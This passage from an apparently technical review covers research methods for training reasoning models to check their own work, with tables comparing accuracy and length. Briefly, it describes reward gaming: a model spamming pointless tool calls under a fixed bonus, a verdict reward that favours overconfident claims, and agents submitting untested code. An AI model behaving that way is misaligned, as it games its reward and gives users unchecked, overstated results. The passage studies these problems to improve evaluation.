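DASH, the method in *Know When to Stop*, comes closer to judging individual checks. It splits a rollout wherever the model states an answer and compares each stated answer with the correct one. A segment that ends in a right answer gets a positive advantage, and one that ends in a wrong answer gets a negative advantage, whether or not the final answer is right.

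Suppose a rollout states 398, then 408, then 408 again, and finally goes back to 398. It fails, and its advantage under GRPO is −1. If each repeated confirmation earns half as much as the one before (an invented rate), the two methods treat it like this:

| Stretch of reasoning | GRPO | DASH |
|---|---|---|
| Works towards 398 | −1 | Slightly positive |
| Rechecks and changes to 408 | −1 | +1 |
| Rechecks and confirms 408 | −1 | +0.5 |
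| Doubts 408 and returns to 398 | −1 | −1, growing to −3 |

Training then reinforces the repair even though the rollout failed, and discourages the doubt that undid it. Confirmations still earn some credit, so DASH treats checks that turn out to be unnecessary much less harshly than the post-answer penalty does. One weakness is that DASH always penalises a stretch from one wrong answer to another, even if ruling out the first was a useful step.

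DASH saves hardly any tokens. When the researchers added it to Dr. GRPO, average length changed by 0.03%. The model used the tokens differently, abandoning its approach 41% less often and pointing out contradictions in its own work 13% more often. Accuracy changed modestly in Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-4B, the small model they used for most experiments:

| Training | Average of four benchmarks | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
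|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 55.7% | 60.5% | 46.1% |
| GRPO | 57.0% | 61.8% | 45.4% |
| GRPO with a bonus for brevity | 56.9% | 58.5% | 45.9% |
| GRPO with DASH | 57.5% | 62.1% | 47.2% |
| Dr. GRPO | 58.1% | 62.2% | 50.3% |
| Dr. GRPO with DASH | 59.5% | 65.3% | 47.5% |

On AIME 2025, DASH raised the score when added to GRPO but lowered it by 2.8 points when added to Dr. GRPO. The researchers' explanation of why DASH works therefore needs more support, because DASH should have helped most on this benchmark, where they found that models moved from right answers to wrong ones most often. GRPO with DASH also beat plain GRPO on two other models, by 1.5 and 4.1 points.

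The brevity bonus, by contrast, rewarded short correct answers regardless of what the reasoning did, and the AIME 2024 score was 3.3 points lower than with plain GRPO. The researchers attribute the drop to a weaker ability to recover from wrong intermediate answers.

DASH has the heaviest requirements of these designs because the model has to state answers as it goes and the trainer has to be able to grade each one. Programming tasks with tests might allow this, but most writing and advice would not.

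### Using the record of past checks

Long and colleagues avoid the answer key altogether. Their method works while the model is in use and leaves its parameters alone. First they collected about 10,000 rechecks from the model's own solutions to contest problems, and GPT-5 labelled each one necessary if it found an error or unnecessary if it changed nothing. When the model later begins a recheck, the system takes these steps:

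1. A small classifier detects the sentence that starts the recheck.
2. A keyword search finds the 30 most similar cases in the record.
3. If more than 80% of them were unnecessary, the system inserts a sentence telling the model that the result needs no further checking.

The system doesn't interrupt the model when it changes its overall approach. The researchers also tried suppressing every recheck they detected. These are averages over five sets of mathematics problems, with the change in length in brackets:

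| Model | Original accuracy | All rechecks suppressed | Selected rechecks suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81.0% | 79.6% (−11.4%) | 81.4% (−8.6%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 66.7% | 64.2% (−11.0%) | 65.8% (−7.8%) |
| QwQ-32B | 82.9% | 81.2% (−12.7%) | 83.5% (−8.9%) |

Selective suppression kept at least 70% of the token saving. Skipping rechecks at random to save that much should have caused roughly 70% of the accuracy loss, but all three models scored about one to two points above that estimate. The record therefore seems to help identify which rechecks matter, though Long and colleagues didn't test random skipping, and small contest sets make the averages noisy.

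The labels have the same hindsight problem, because a check is labeled "unnecessary" if it changed nothing. The system will suppress a recheck even if rechecking found an error in five of the 30 similar cases. A user who can't tolerate errors can choose a stricter threshold. Raising it from 80% to about 95% preserved more accuracy but saved fewer tokens.

This method needs a record of similar cases when it is used. On an unfamiliar kind of task, the nearest matches may have little in common with the current check, and first answers are also more likely to be wrong. Another drawback is that the inserted sentence adds an unverified assurance to the reasoning.

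### Training on examples of verification

Other designs aim to make models check more or check better. In *Marco DeepResearch*, Zhu, Jia and colleagues (2026) built verification into the examples used to train a research agent. One model splits a question into parts, another searches the web for each part, and a third uses web tools to independently check the partial results and the final answer. If a check fails, the system redoes that step. The researchers then rewrote each full record as the work of a single agent and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on these records.

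Adding these examples to ordinary ones raised scores by an average of 2.0 points on four benchmarks. Most of the gain came from GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, where the score rose from 57.6% to 62.8%. Scores on the two web-browsing tests rose by less than a point each. The second training set also contained additional material, so the verification steps may not explain the whole gain.

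Checking during use helped more. The finished agent can verify its own candidate answers and continue searching, within a limit of 600 tool calls. Zhu and colleagues compared this with an agent that only restarts from scratch when it gets stuck:

| Benchmark | Restarts only | Restarts and verification |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 61.5% | 69.9% |
| xBench-DeepSearch | 72.0% | 82.0% |
| BrowseComp, 200 questions | 23.7% | 32.3% |
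| BrowseComp-ZH | 38.9% | 47.1% |

The average gain was 8.8 points, about four times the gain from the training examples. The agent can do these checks without an answer key, but it needs a generous budget and questions whose answers are easier to verify than to find. Penalizing each call during training would discourage these checks.

Filtering training examples can also favour sound reasoning. In *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026), a model trained for five rounds on its own solutions to GSM8K problems. Its score on the harder MATH-500 rose from 45.5% to 51.2% when it trained only on solutions that passed every check of their reasoning, but only to 46.2% when it trained on every solution with a correct answer. In the first round, the checks rejected about a third of the solutions with correct answers, so rewarding the final answer alone would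 have reinforced a lot of faulty work.

### Bonuses for tool calls

A simpler idea is to reward the model for each tool call, which protects external checks without having to identify the useful ones. *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* (Qin, Tan and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Qwen2.5-32B, which could run code while solving mathematics problems. Without a bonus, the model made many programming errors early in training, such as using undefined variables, and soon stopped using code. With a constant bonus, it made more and more calls until it had no room left to submit a final answer, and accuracy fell.

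A fixed bonus rewards a pointless call as much as a useful one. The check in the earlier example adds 0.031 to the expected reward for correctness. With a bonus of 0.05 per call, a call that only prints "hello" would earn more than that.

Qin and colleagues therefore reduce the bonus as training goes on, so that the model learns to use the tool early and the bonus has less influence later. In their ablation, the fading bonus raised accuracy on AIME 2025 from 56.9% to 60.1% with a 16,000-token context, and from 60.5% to 61.0% with a context twice as long. The fading bonus may not remove every unnecessary call. On questions that required searching, the trained models made over 14 calls each, and the 14-billion-parameter version scored only 0.2 points higher than an earlier method.

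### Rewards for an accurate verdict

A more precise incentive is to reward the model for knowing whether its answer is right. Pan, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *FABSVer*, have the model write its reasoning, its answer and a verdict on that answer in a single response. If the format is valid, the reward is:

| | Verdict is accurate | Verdict is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | 1.0 | 0.5 |
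| Answer is wrong | 0.25 | 0 |

Under this scheme, a check can increase the expected reward even when it doesn't change the answer, which it couldn't do if only correctness were rewarded. Suppose half of a model's first answers are right, and a check flags 40% of the wrong ones but can't correct them. If it raises no false alarms, it adds 0.05 to the expected reward.

However, these reward values encourage overconfidence. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is p for calling it right and 0.25 + 0.25p for calling it wrong. Calling it right is better whenever p is above one third, so a model that maximised this reward would call an answer right even at an estimated 40% chance of being right. Rewarding accurate verdicts on right and wrong answers equally would move the threshold to one half.

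Pan and colleagues report that three small Qwen2.5 models solved problems better and gave better verdicts when trained with their method than with earlier ones. Training took 51% to 71% as long as with the earlier methods, because those generate each verdict in a separate pass.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, went further and removed the reward for solving problems. Their models solve problems, then earn reward only for judging whether given solutions of their own are right. The training batches contain equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so a model can't succeed by always approving. They compared this with ordinary training on six sets of mathematics problems:

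| Model | Trained to solve | Trained to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 20.2%, 1,604 tokens | 21.7%, 1,227 tokens |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28.5%, 3,273 tokens | 29.5%, 1,936 tokens |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.9%, 4,458 tokens | 38.4%, 1,152 tokens |

The models trained to judge solved about as many problems with much less text and without a length penalty. Chen and colleagues think these models got better at recognising when a check was needed. Training to solve problems may also have made the other models' responses longer, as reinforcement learning often does, while training to judge avoided this. The table doesn't include the original models, so we can't distinguish between these explanations. The 7B average also doesn't show a drop on AIME 2025, from 18.1% to 11.7%.

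Training the models to solve problems did not reliably improve their ability to judge solutions. When they assessed solutions written by DeepSeek-R1-7B, training to solve changed their accuracy by +0.4, −4.6 and +4.4 points for the three model sizes, while training to judge raised it by 16.7, 5.9 and 5.0 points. This is some of the best evidence that checking is a separate skill that developers can train directly.

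Both methods need reference answers during training to grade the verdicts, but the trained model can give a verdict without one. Explicit checking may also take extra time. *SVSR* (2026), which trains models to verify and correct their reasoning about images, acknowledges that checking slows responses, but it also reports that the trained model was more accurate even when it didn't write out the checks.

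### What an evaluator should report

Accuracy and average length can't show whether a design kept the useful checks. An evaluator should compare the trained model with a copy trained on the same tasks without the cost pressure, and report at least the following:

| Measure | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Accuracy at several token limits | A gain at low limits and a loss at high ones |
| Errors repaired, answers spoiled and checks made | Fewer repairs, even if each takes fewer checks |
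| Tests run between the last edit and submission | More work submitted without a test |
| Results on unfamiliar tasks | A loss that doesn't appear on tasks like the training set |

*Correct, Concise and Complete* measures performance across token limits with a curve that counts an answer only if it is right and shorter than a given length. The curve is more useful than the single score the paper derives from it. Some of the published scores are higher than the model's accuracy, which the formula doesn't allow. The evaluator should also test the model with far more tokens than its training cap, and at its highest effort setting if it has one.

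Errors caught per check is a good measure of efficiency but a poor one of safety, because it can improve while the model repairs fewer errors. Suppose two copies of a model, one trained with a length penalty and one without, each get 100 first answers wrong. The copy without the penalty makes 2,000 checks and repairs 40 errors, or one for every 50 checks. The penalised copy makes 500 checks and repairs 30, or about one for every 17. By this measure the penalised copy is about three times as efficient, but ten more of its errors reach the user. The evaluator should therefore also report the share of wrong first answers that each copy repairs and the share of right ones it spoils. Planting the same errors in both copies' work makes the comparison fairer, because their own first answers will differ.

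Counts of checking words can't replace these rates. *Graph-Based Chain-of-Thought Pruning for Reducing Redundant Reflections in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that a model wrote "wait" and "check" less often and "therefore" more often after training. A model that had stopped catching its mistakes would produce the same pattern.

For a coding agent, most of the evidence is in the log. The evaluator can count how many submissions the agent didn't test after its last edit, and how many of those would have failed a test. The second count shows whether the agent skips tests only on trivial changes or indiscriminately.

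Unfamiliar tasks should include some that allow shortcuts mathematics training would never have penalized, like the spelling and refactoring tasks in the MATS project. Hard problems should be scored separately, with enough attempts at each to detect a drop of a few points.
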